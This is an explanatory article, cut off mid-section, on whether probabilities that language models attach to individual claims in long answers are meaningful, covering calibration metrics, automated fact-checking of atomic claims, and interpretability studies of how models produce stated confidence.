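# Probabilities attached to individual claims in long AI-written text, and whether they mean anything

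## What is a claim-level probability, and what would make it informative?

A claim-level probability is a number that a writer puts beside one statement in a text, as the chance that the statement is true. Some expert reports grade their findings in a similar way, and in recent years researchers have tried to get the same from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can ask such a model for a biography and add that every sentence should end with a percentage. The result might look like this life of an invented Norwegian mapmaker:

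> Ingrid Ravnskog was a Norwegian cartographer (90%). She grew up in Bergen (90%). Her father sold ships' supplies (50%). She studied geography in Uppsala (80%). In 1912 she opened a map workshop in Riga with her brother Nils (80%). The workshop charted the eastern Baltic for fishing fleets (80%). The Baltic Geographical Society awarded her its gold medal (80%). She was the first woman to receive that medal (90%). She spoke six languages (50%). She died in Tallinn in 1951 (90%).

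Ravnskog is fictional, so we can choose the facts of her life. Suppose eight of the ten sentences are true. The Riga sentence is false because the workshop opened in 1913, and the sentence about languages is false because she spoke four, not six.

A claim here is any statement in a text that is either true or false. An atomic claim states a single fact. "She grew up in Bergen" is atomic, while the Riga sentence contains five details: the workshop, the city, the year, the brother and his name.

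Ten separate figures are useful because their average, 78%, would not help a reader find the biography's two errors. The average is also not the chance that the whole text is right, which would be about 7% if errors were independent. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the case in terms of decisions: someone who accepts a single claim at a well-calibrated 0.85 has about a 15% risk of error, whereas 0.85 for a full response averages over very different sentences.

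### The percentage is text too

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or a random one, weighted by probability, and the model runs again with that token added to the text.

When the model reaches the bracket after "She grew up in Bergen", it writes "90" because that is a likely continuation of everything before it. Nothing in the procedure requires a separate calculation about Bergen. *ConfTuner* (2025) presents a method for training models to state their confidence, and it starts from the problem that a model outputs a string of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", not a numeric probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, suspected that their model could produce a figure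 like 96% only if that exact token had appeared in its training examples. A model may well have learned to write "50" where its knowledge is thin, but showing that it has requires evidence beyond the number itself.

A figure that the model writes out in this way is its stated confidence. Papers usually call it verbalized confidence.

Token probabilities, which the model computes as it writes, are a different signal that readers seldom see. Their product across a sentence is the probability of that exact wording, so six tokens at 0.8 each give 0.26, however sure the model may be of the fact. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.8, but this doesn't resolve an objection from Lin and colleagues that token probability concerns ways of expressing a claim rather than the claim itself. "She grew up in Bergen" and "Bergen was her childhood home" state the same fact, but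 the model has to divide probability between them. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that turned police crash narratives into data, makes the same distinction. Neither of the two vendors whose models it used exposed token probabilities, so the researchers had to ask the models to state figures. With more access, a partial solution is to show the model its finished claim, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the single token "True".

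A user can measure sampling agreement without access to the model's internals, by requesting the Ravnskog biography ten times with some randomness in the decoding and counting how many versions mention Bergen. *DECK* (2026), a scheme for sorting model errors, proposes this count for each claim in a long text, though its experiments used short answers. It describes matching claims across versions that reword and reorder them as an open problem.

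Agreement between repeated answers also fails to catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then had each model answer them three more times. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them all three times.

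So these signals can disagree, and there is no settled ranking of them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons with conflicting results, and finds that the best signal can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

### What "80%" could refer to

The plainest reading of the 80% attached to the Riga sentence is that the whole sentence has an 80% chance of being true. But four of its five details are right, so someone could also correctly call it "80% right", even though the sentence as a whole is false. The figure could also mean that a source probably supports the sentence, or that the model would write it again in eight drafts out of ten. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests another reading in its title, that the figure may reflect how committed the model is to the claim.

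Researchers mix these up in practice. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They prompted the model to rate how certain it was that the whole sentence was factually correct. But the reference score, which comes from a fact-checking model, measures how much of the sentence is correct: 10 for wholly accurate, 7 to 9 for generally accurate with minor issues. The Riga sentence would probably get an 8 from that checker, and a stated confidence of 8 would then count as perfect.

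Checking a claim against a source doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims, each with its own probability, and had a second model check them against Wikipedia. For 12 of the claims, there wasn't enough evidence to support or refute them, but all 12 may be true. A claim that a source does support may still be false, because the source itself can be wrong.

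From here on, "80%" means that the claim has an 80% chance of being true, whatever readers take such numbers to mean. People need to know this chance before relying on a sentence. It can also be checked, since the claim turns out true or false, and the rules of probability apply to it directly. Most of the research uses the same target. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 146 judged their methods against correctness. Only 11 used grounding in a source, and 6 used the agreement between a model's own signals.

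The choice forces a yes or no on sentences that are partly right, so a strict checker will fail the Riga sentence over one wrong year. Splitting text into atomic claims removes most of this problem, because a claim that states a single fact is rarely just partly right.

### How to score the figures

A model is calibrated if, among all answers to which it assigns probability p, a share p is correct. Lin and colleagues write this condition as Pr(correct | p) = p. In the Ravnskog biography, all four claims at 90% are true, as are three of the four at 80% and one of the two at 50%. These shares are close to the stated probabilities, but a group of four claims can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% true, so showing whether a model is calibrated takes hundreds of claims, more than any single short text contains.

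Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch in one number. It groups claims by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Ravnskog the gaps are 0.10, 0.05 and 0, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends on the grouping. If all ten claims are in one group, the ECE falls to 0.02, the gap between 78% average confidence and 80% accuracy, even though the claims and their probabilities are the same.

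Discrimination is how well the figures rank true claims above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher figure than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The eight true and two false claims here make 16 pairs. The true claim has the higher figure in 11 pairs, the same figure in 4 and the lower figure in 1, so the AUROC is (11 + 2)/16, or 0.81.

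The Brier score measures both together. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A true claim given 90% scores 0.01, and the false Riga sentence, given 80%, scores 0.64. The mean over the whole biography is 0.13.

A standard decomposition splits that 0.13 into three parts. A forecaster who knows only that 80% of the claims are true would score 0.16. Sorting the claims into groups that are more and less likely to be true lowers the score by 0.035 (the resolution), and miscalibration raises it by 0.005.

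Coherence needs no facts about Ravnskog at all. It is the agreement of several probabilities with the rules of probability, whatever the truth turns out to be. The biography gives 80% to the claim that she won the medal and 90% to the claim that she was the first woman to win it. Since the first woman to win a medal must have won it, the 90% can't stand above the 80%. A defender might say that the 90% assumes she won the medal, but then it isn't the chance that the sentence is true. A real example comes from the tagged texts in *LoVeC*. A model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the purpose wrote about *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court case on expert testimony. It gave 8 out of 10 to a sentence that handed the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisors, and 10 out of 10 to one that made the trial judge the gatekeeper. The two can hardly both hold. (It is the judge.)

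### Calibrated and useless, or well ranked and wrong

The same ten sentences could instead all be marked 80%. Alternatively, the eight true sentences could be marked 99% and the two false ones 95%.

| Figures on the ten sentences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 80% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 99% if true, 95% if false | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

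Giving every claim 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader find the errors. The 99/95 scheme separates true claims from false ones perfectly, but a reader who takes 95% at face value will believe two false claims, and its Brier score is worse than the constant's. Mapping 95% to something near zero could correct this, but learning that mapping requires a set of claims that have already been checked.

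Real models show something close to each failure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their figures are therefore nearly constant, and they are also not calibrated.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that a model's stated confidence can be well calibrated after adjustment and still be less informative than another signal. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on short factual and mathematical questions. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. For the main comparison they used verbal labels such as "fairly confident", which they converted to probabilities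 and recalibrated. On 842 questions, with ten confidence groups, stated confidence then had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement. Its ECE was low because the recalibrated probabilities were clustered near the average accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant choosing the worse signal.

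A similar problem occurs in long text. Zhang and colleagues asked an untrained Llama-3-8B for sentence-level scores on WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. Its calibration error was only 0.06, but its scores barely correlated with the checker's (rank correlation 0.09). On biographies, the same model's calibration error was 0.24. The most likely explanation for the low error on WildHallu is that the model's usual score happened to be close to its accuracy on that set.

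The 100 claims from Meyer and colleagues are tentative evidence that probabilities can rank claims decently while being poorly calibrated. DeepSeek Flash wrote its probabilities together with the claims, and they separated supported from contradicted claims with an AUROC of 0.88. Yet the probabilities for contradicted claims averaged 83%. Only five claims were contradicted, so this example illustrates the pattern but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

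### From one figure per answer to one per claim

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to get a language model to express calibrated confidence in words. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to follow each of its answers to arithmetic questions with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". Each label was the model's own accuracy on that type of question, so if it got 61% of one type of subtraction right, every question of that type was labeled 61%. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of problem.

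These results are a good reason to include a constant probability in every comparison. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), the stated probabilities scored better than a constant carried over from training, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.34. On multiplication and division, both scored about 0.15, and the constant had less than half the calibration error. Each stated probability applied to a single short answer, and Lin and colleagues left long-form answers to future work.

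That work began attaching figures to individual sentences, and then to individual claims. *LoVeC* tags sentences in two set-ups, called here free tagging and fixed-text tagging. In free tagging, the model writes the text and its figures together, as in the Ravnskog biography. In fixed-text tagging, it assigns figures to existing sentences, so only the figures can vary. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model breaks its answer into atomic claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, for comparison with a true-or-false label.

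The percentages in a text like Ravnskog's must meet four conditions to be informative. First, over many checked claims, they must match how often the claims are right, tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones, and do better than giving every claim the same percentage. Second, they must be consistent with one another, which the percentages on the two medal sentences are not. Third, asking for them should not make the text worse. A model that has to put a number on the Riga workshop may write "before the First World War" instead of 1912, or drop the sentence, which lowers the risk of error but leaves the biography with less information. Fourth, readers must understand what 80% is supposed to mean, because even a well-calibrated figure will mislead someone who thinks it means that four-fifths of the sentence is right.

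## How can a probability on a single sentence be checked against the truth?

Someone has to check which sentences in a real biography are true, whereas we could decide this for the ten in Ravnskog's. A calibration test needs hundreds of claims checked. Researchers usually split the text into claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, look for evidence, label the claim, and compare the labels with the probabilities.

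In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for the first four steps. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the texts into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labeled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. A text's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. The average was 42% for InstructGPT, 58% for ChatGPT and 71% for PerplexityAI.

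Those texts had no probabilities attached. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) added the fifth step for seven open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. GPT-4o split their long answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google Search. The researchers compared the results with confidence figures obtained for each claim after the answers were written. Models that seemed well calibrated with one figure per answer did worse claim by claim, partly because figures that are too high and too low cancel out when averaged over an answer.

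### Splitting without changing the meaning

The Riga sentence splits into five claims, one for each detail. The next sentence begins "The workshop", and a checker given only that sentence can't tell which workshop it means. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) pointed out in *VERISCORE* that FActScore's splitter produced claims with the same problem, such as "His notable film credits include The Game". Their own splitter takes in up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it.

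It is hard to tell how much context a claim needs just by reading it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulations. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear on its own, but a search might find him opposing regulations on health care, and the checker would then call a true sentence false. To test for missing context, they look up evidence for the claim as extracted and for a version with all the context added, and see whether the verdict changes.

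They also argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes two claims, but further splitting could produce "California exists". Claims like that are nearly always true, so they raise a text's measured accuracy without informing the reader. Song and colleagues found an example in SAFE, an earlier search-based checker, which split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

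Automatic splitting usually preserves the meaning of the original text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers. One claim misstated its source and 13 needed context to make sense. But the list of claims can change from one run to the next. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, and fewer than half of the responses produced the same list both times. *ElementCheck* (2026) tries to reduce this instability by checking the factual elements of a sentence and relying less on a full split.

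Splitting a sentence into claims creates another problem if the text already gives a probability for each sentence. The 80% on the Riga sentence is the chance that all five details are right, and each detail is at least as likely to be right as all five together. If a researcher copies the 80% onto each of the five claims, a well-judged probability will look underconfident. The probability and the label have to apply to the same unit, either the sentence or the atomic claim.

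### Labels from people and from software

Human labeling for FActScore cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score.

That accuracy is for the average over many texts, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. Random labels, which average 50%, came within 7.5 points of the human score of 42.5% for InstructGPT. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller LLaMA-based checker, but its averages were further off on two of the three systems because most of its mistakes went in the same direction. Testing claim-level probabilities requires correct individual labels, which a good average doesn't guarantee.

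VeriScore, from Song and colleagues, checks claims against the web instead of Wikipedia. It uses each claim as a Google query, collects up to ten result snippets, and has a language model decide whether they support the claim. This method is still common, with newer models as judges. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge.

The best recent estimate of its error rate comes from Amatya and colleagues. Two of them labeled 300 claims, written by Llama-3.1-8B and five retrained versions of it, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two people agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Its errors were lopsided: it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. (The two people agreed with each other on 78%.)

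Such errors badly distort a calibration test. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in the original model's biographies. If the audit's rates held for all of them, then out of every 100 claims, about 34 of the 35 accepted ones and 23 of the 65 rejected ones would be correct, for a total of 57. A model whose probabilities averaged 57% would be right on average, but VeriScore's labels would make it look overconfident by 22 points. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale when they overturned 15 of the 20 "contradicted" labels that a model had given to biographical claims.

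Checking is harder still for research reports, whose claims often rest on several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from reports that search-using models had written on specialist questions. Four checkers that work from search snippets, including SAFE and VeriScore, scored between 52% and 59% running on GPT-4.1, below the roughly 60% they would have scored by calling every sentence supported. VeriScore recognized only 37% of the supported sentences, because it tends to reject a claim when its search finds nothing.

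Huang and colleagues designed a checker that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions. It reached 83% accuracy with GPT-4.1, at about $1.16 per claim, and 87% with GPT-5. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because disputes raised by the checker helped settle the benchmark's labels. Human experts also make mistakes. Specialists working alone in their own fields were right on 60.8% of hidden test claims, most of which contained a planted error. After three rounds of reviewing the checkers' verdicts and evidence, they were right on 90.9%.

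Even good automatic labels are wrong for more than one claim in ten. They can still reveal that a model is overconfident if it writes 95% on everything and is right half the time. But to tell whether claims marked 94% are true 94% or 88% of the time, people must also check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected claims and correct for the errors they find.

### Partly true, undecided and undecidable claims

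In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Huang and colleagues give a whole sentence the label of its worst part. Zhang and colleagues score each sentence between 0 and 1 for how much of it is right.

The correct probability for a sentence depends on which of the two rules is used. Suppose that each fact in a text independently has a 95% chance of being true. Under the partial-credit rule, the average sentence is 95% right. Under the strict rule, a sentence with 4.4 facts counts as right only if all of them are true, which happens about 80% of the time (0.95 to the power 4.4). A model that writes 95% after each sentence is therefore calibrated under the partial-credit rule but overconfident by 15 points under the strict one. Papers use the name "Brier score" under both rules, so a reader comparing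 two papers has to check how each labeled its sentences.

Missing evidence can change the outcome of the check even more. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from various kinds of long answers against search results. The search results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%) and left 135 (42%) undecided. Accuracy is 55% if undecided claims count as unsupported, as they do in VeriScore, and 95% if they are left out. A model that gave every claim a 90% probability would therefore be overconfident by 35 points under the first method and underconfident by 5 under the second.

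The choice of source has a similar effect. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographical claims against the web and against the subjects' Wikipedia articles, which leave out many true facts about them. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported.

Leaving out undecided claims probably makes accuracy look higher than it is. Claims about obscure subjects are harder to check because less has been written about them, and models are also least accurate about these subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The undecided claims are therefore probably false more often than the rest. It is better to report a range. Of the 100 biographical claims from Meyer and colleagues, 83 had support and 12 were undecided, so accuracy is between 83% and 95%.

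For some claims, more evidence wouldn't help. Song and colleagues quote a model's sentence that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A search can confirm the impeachment, but whether it set that precedent is a historian's judgment, and splitting the sentence into smaller claims loses the connection it asserts. VeriScore filters out advice, opinions and fiction, but a sentence like this one looks factual and gets through.

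Ambiguity is common even in the benchmarks that researchers use to test checkers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 of these benchmarks, after removing statements that no one could verify. They still found 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabeled. Some items depended on whether 1,000 is a fair report of 1,000.3, others on facts that the source document left out. Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the wrong labels raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 73 to 85 out of 100, so much of its apparent error had come from the benchmarks. The same changes moved a small specialized checker from second place to fifth.

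A probability on a disputed judgment might still mean something, such as the share of historians who would agree with it, but testing that would require a survey of historians. Researchers who test probabilities against the truth have to remove such claims, and they should report how many they removed. If a report is mostly interpretation, the calibration result may cover only its dates and names.

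### Fixed text and free text

Zhang and colleagues test probabilities in both set-ups from the previous section. In fixed-text tagging, the model assigns each sentence a probability after seeing the question and the earlier sentences with their probabilities, but not the later sentences. Every model rates the same sentences, so the labels, the difficulty and the share of true claims are constant, and any difference in results comes from the probabilities.

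In free tagging, only the question is the same for every model, so each model is scored on a different set of claims. This is closer to what a user gets when asking for a biography with a probability on each claim. But a model can improve its score by making safer claims, without getting better at judging whether they are true.

The two set-ups can give different results for the same model. On the WildHallu topics, a Llama-3-8B model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to state its confidence was better calibrated on fixed text (a calibration error of 0.025, against 0.082 on free text), but its scores ranked sentences better on free text (a rank correlation of 0.63, against 0.57 on fixed text). Both the sentences and the scores had changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

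Pooling claims from different texts can make a model's probabilities seem better at finding errors than they are. Suppose a model assigns 60% to each of 100 claims from a difficult fixed text, 60 of them true, and 94% to each of 100 claims from a cautious free text, 94 of them true. Within each text, the probabilities don't help find the errors, and the AUROC is 0.5. When the 200 claims are pooled, the AUROC rises to 0.74 because most of the false claims come from the text with the lower probability. The same thing happens when a test mixes biographies of famous and obscure people. To find out whether the probabilities can identify the weak sentence in a text, researchers have to compare claims within that text.

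### When nearly every claim is true

Meyer and colleagues could decide whether 88 claims were true, and 83 of them (94%) were. If 940 of 1,000 claims were true and a model assigned 94% to every one, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5, as with the constant 80% on the Ravnskog biography. But its Brier score would be 0.94 × 0.06² + 0.06 × 0.94² = 0.0564, which looks excellent.

The low Brier score comes entirely from the easy material. The same trick on ChatGPT's biographies from 2023, with 58% on every fact, would have scored 0.24. To separate the quality of the figures from the difficulty of the text, we can use the decomposition that the Ravnskog example introduced, here in full:

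Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Put all claims with the same figure in one group. Let w be the group's share of all claims, p its figure, t the share of its claims that are true, and T the share of all claims that are true. Then:

- reliability is the sum of w(p − t)² over the groups, and measures miscalibration, so lower is better (despite the name);
- resolution is the sum of w(t − T)², and measures how far the groups differ from the average, so higher is better;
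- uncertainty is T(1 − T), which depends on the claims alone.

If every claim is marked 94%, there is only one group, and its probability equals the overall share of true claims. Reliability and resolution are therefore both zero, and the whole 0.0564 is uncertainty. A second model might mark 800 of the 1,000 claims 99% and the other 200 claims 74%. Of these, 792 and 148 are true, respectively. A third model might pick out the same 200 claims but mark them 97%.

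| Figures on 1,000 claims, 940 true | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.0564 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% on 800, 74% on 200 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0464 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 99% on 800, 97% on 200 | 0.0106 | 0.0100 | 0.0570 | 0.046 | 0.85 |

The second model's figures are far more useful than the constant. A reader who checks only the 200 claims marked 74% will find 52 of the 60 errors. The Brier score improves by 0.01, which is a larger gain than it looks because even perfect foresight would improve it by only 0.0564. The third model's figures are just as good for finding errors but score worse than the constant, as the 99/95 scheme did for Ravnskog.

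Rescaling the probabilities can bring them closer to the observed accuracy, but it does not improve how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, one rescaling method cut the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.013 on short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while a measure of that separation stayed at 0.523.

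### A thousand claims may be worth two hundred

Claims from one text tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses Ravnskog with another mapmaker, it may get her birthplace, her brother and her medal wrong. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate, and suggested that earlier errors carry over into later sentences. So 20 claims from one biography are a weaker test of the probabilities than one claim from each of 20 biographies.

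Survey statisticians use a standard correction for correlation within groups, called the design effect. If each text has m claims and the correctness of any two of them has a correlation of r, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 claims per text and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A test on 1,000 claims from 50 such texts therefore measures accuracy about as precisely as a test on 208 independent claims (1,000/4.8). At 94% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.2.

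The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. The real value will vary with the topic and the model, so researchers should estimate it from their own labels. A simple alternative is to resample whole texts rather than single claims when calculating margins of error.

Longer texts add little, because at a correlation of 0.2, 50 texts can never be equivalent to more than 250 independent claims, however many sentences each one has. Spreading the same 1,000 claims over 200 texts, with five claims from each, lowers the design effect to 1.8 and makes them equivalent to about 556 independent claims. The biographies from Meyer and colleagues had five claims for each of 20 people, so at the same correlation their 100 claims would be equivalent to only about 56 independent ones.

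## Where does the number come from inside the model?

The same next-token procedure writes the sentence about Bergen and the "(90%)" after it, but the procedure could draw on several things when it arrives at 90. Researchers have proposed four accounts, which lead to different predictions:

- The model imitates how people write percentages. The figure should then depend more on the wording of the request than on anything about Bergen.
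- The model converts the token probabilities of the sentence into a percentage. The figure should then rise and fall with them.
- The model evaluates the finished claim in a separate computation. The figure should then carry information that the token probabilities lack.
- The figure signals the model's readiness to stand by the claim. It should then be better at predicting whether the model would keep the claim, given a chance to withdraw it, than whether the claim is true.

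More than one of these explanations can be right. For example, a model could evaluate its claim and then express the result in the round numbers that people use.

### Habits from the training text

All ten figures in the Ravnskog biography are 50, 80 or 90, and real models give figures that are about as repetitive. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that the models of the time gave multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%. Percentages in their training text follow a similar pattern, so it was natural to guess that the models were imitating it.

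Much stronger models still favor round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. GPT-5.2's most common figure was 95, which it gave 42% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. For every model, the three most common figures made up at least 78% of the replies. Dai and Wang also tried odd scales, such as 0 to 73. On that scale, a model that first estimated a probability and then converted it would write 69 for 95%, but the models still favored round numbers.

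Habit clearly affects which numbers a model gives, but its choice among them can still be informative. GPT-5.2's figures ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Every model also separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, by a measure that adjusts for task difficulty.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested the imitation account on models whose training data is public. For each short answer, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the probability given. They estimated each document's influence by comparing how training on it would adjust the model with how training on the model's own output would. For OLMo2-13B, the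 documents about the subject had more influence than the others in only about 44% of the comparisons, which fits the imitation account. The share was 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B, which doesn't fit that account.

However, this method may not isolate the figure, because the results hardly changed when the researchers left the figure out of the calculation. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the measure responds mainly to the question and the wording of the request.

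Some small models also seem to have a default towards high numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B 450 puzzles of the following kind. A pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue box? The right reply is that it might be. When the model had to complete a sentence about the pencil, it wrongly expressed certainty on 14% of the puzzles that had no definite answer. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 on 80% of them. (Part of the difference may come from the question, since a model can be certain that a puzzle has no definite answer.)

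The researchers then strengthened 20 internal features, patterns of activity they had linked to expressions of uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. In this model, at least, an internal change can make the wording more cautious, for example by turning "is" into "might", and still leave the number at the top of the scale.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced a similar push toward high numbers to particular parts of two models with 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers to which the models had assigned high confidence and replaced each with the right answer, without changing the rest of the prompt. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for a high number, and searched for the components responsible. Most were in the middle and later layers, and largely the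 same ones were responsible on trivia and exam questions. On two sets of trivia questions, cutting less than 0.6% of the connections between components removed about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Because the researchers selected cases where the right answer reduced confidence, their result explains one kind of overconfidence but not every number a model gives.

### An evaluation stored just after the answer

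The token-probability account is the simplest of the four, but stated confidence often differs from token probabilities. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found a fairly weak correlation between the two. For one GPT model, they were correlated on one dataset and almost unrelated on another.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the figure inside the model. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. They had it answer trivia questions, usually in a few tokens, then showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and "Confidence:". The model replied with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of probabilities.

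At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the model can use when it processes later tokens. Information only flows forward, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that come after it. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, the line break should have no special role. But if the model has already evaluated its answer by the line break, changing the activations there should change the rating.

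The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. The researchers averaged the activations separately for the 25 answers the model had rated highest and the 25 it had rated lowest, and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" for confidence. Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings on new questions, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering at the next token had no effect. At the line break, steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, and at the final colon it worked best in layers 30 to 35. This suggests that the information is at the line break first and reaches the colon later.

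Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, while leaving the answer averaged. This recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same one token later recovered none. The line break therefore holds some of the information, but it is probably not the only place that does.

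The activations at the line break might still have encoded only the answer's content, not a judgment of it. To test this, the researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-rated answer and inserted them at the line break after a high-rated answer to a different question. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating. Because any swap causes some disruption, they compared these results with swaps between answers that had similar ratings.

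Finally, they cut the links that carry information from one position to another. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% in a prompt with very short instructions. With the full instructions, this cut made no difference, probably because the information could also travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

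The evaluation at the line break contains much more than token probabilities. Six summary statistics of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening just before the answer, at the position that determines the probabilities for its first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

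Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model automatically evaluates how well its answer fits the question, before anyone asks for a rating. The main pattern also held for ratings given as percentages from 0 to 100, for mathematics and exam questions, and for two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small. A possible weakness is that the prompt opened by announcing a question and the model's earlier answer, which might itself suggest that an evaluation is coming.

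Gemma's ratings draw on more information than the average token probability, but they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Much of the extra information must therefore be about something other than whether the answer is right.

### Right, or ready to stand by it

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran's follow-up paper, proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. The experiment covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2, and had two stages. In the first, the model answered a question and stated its confidence, with no hint of the second stage. In the second, it saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

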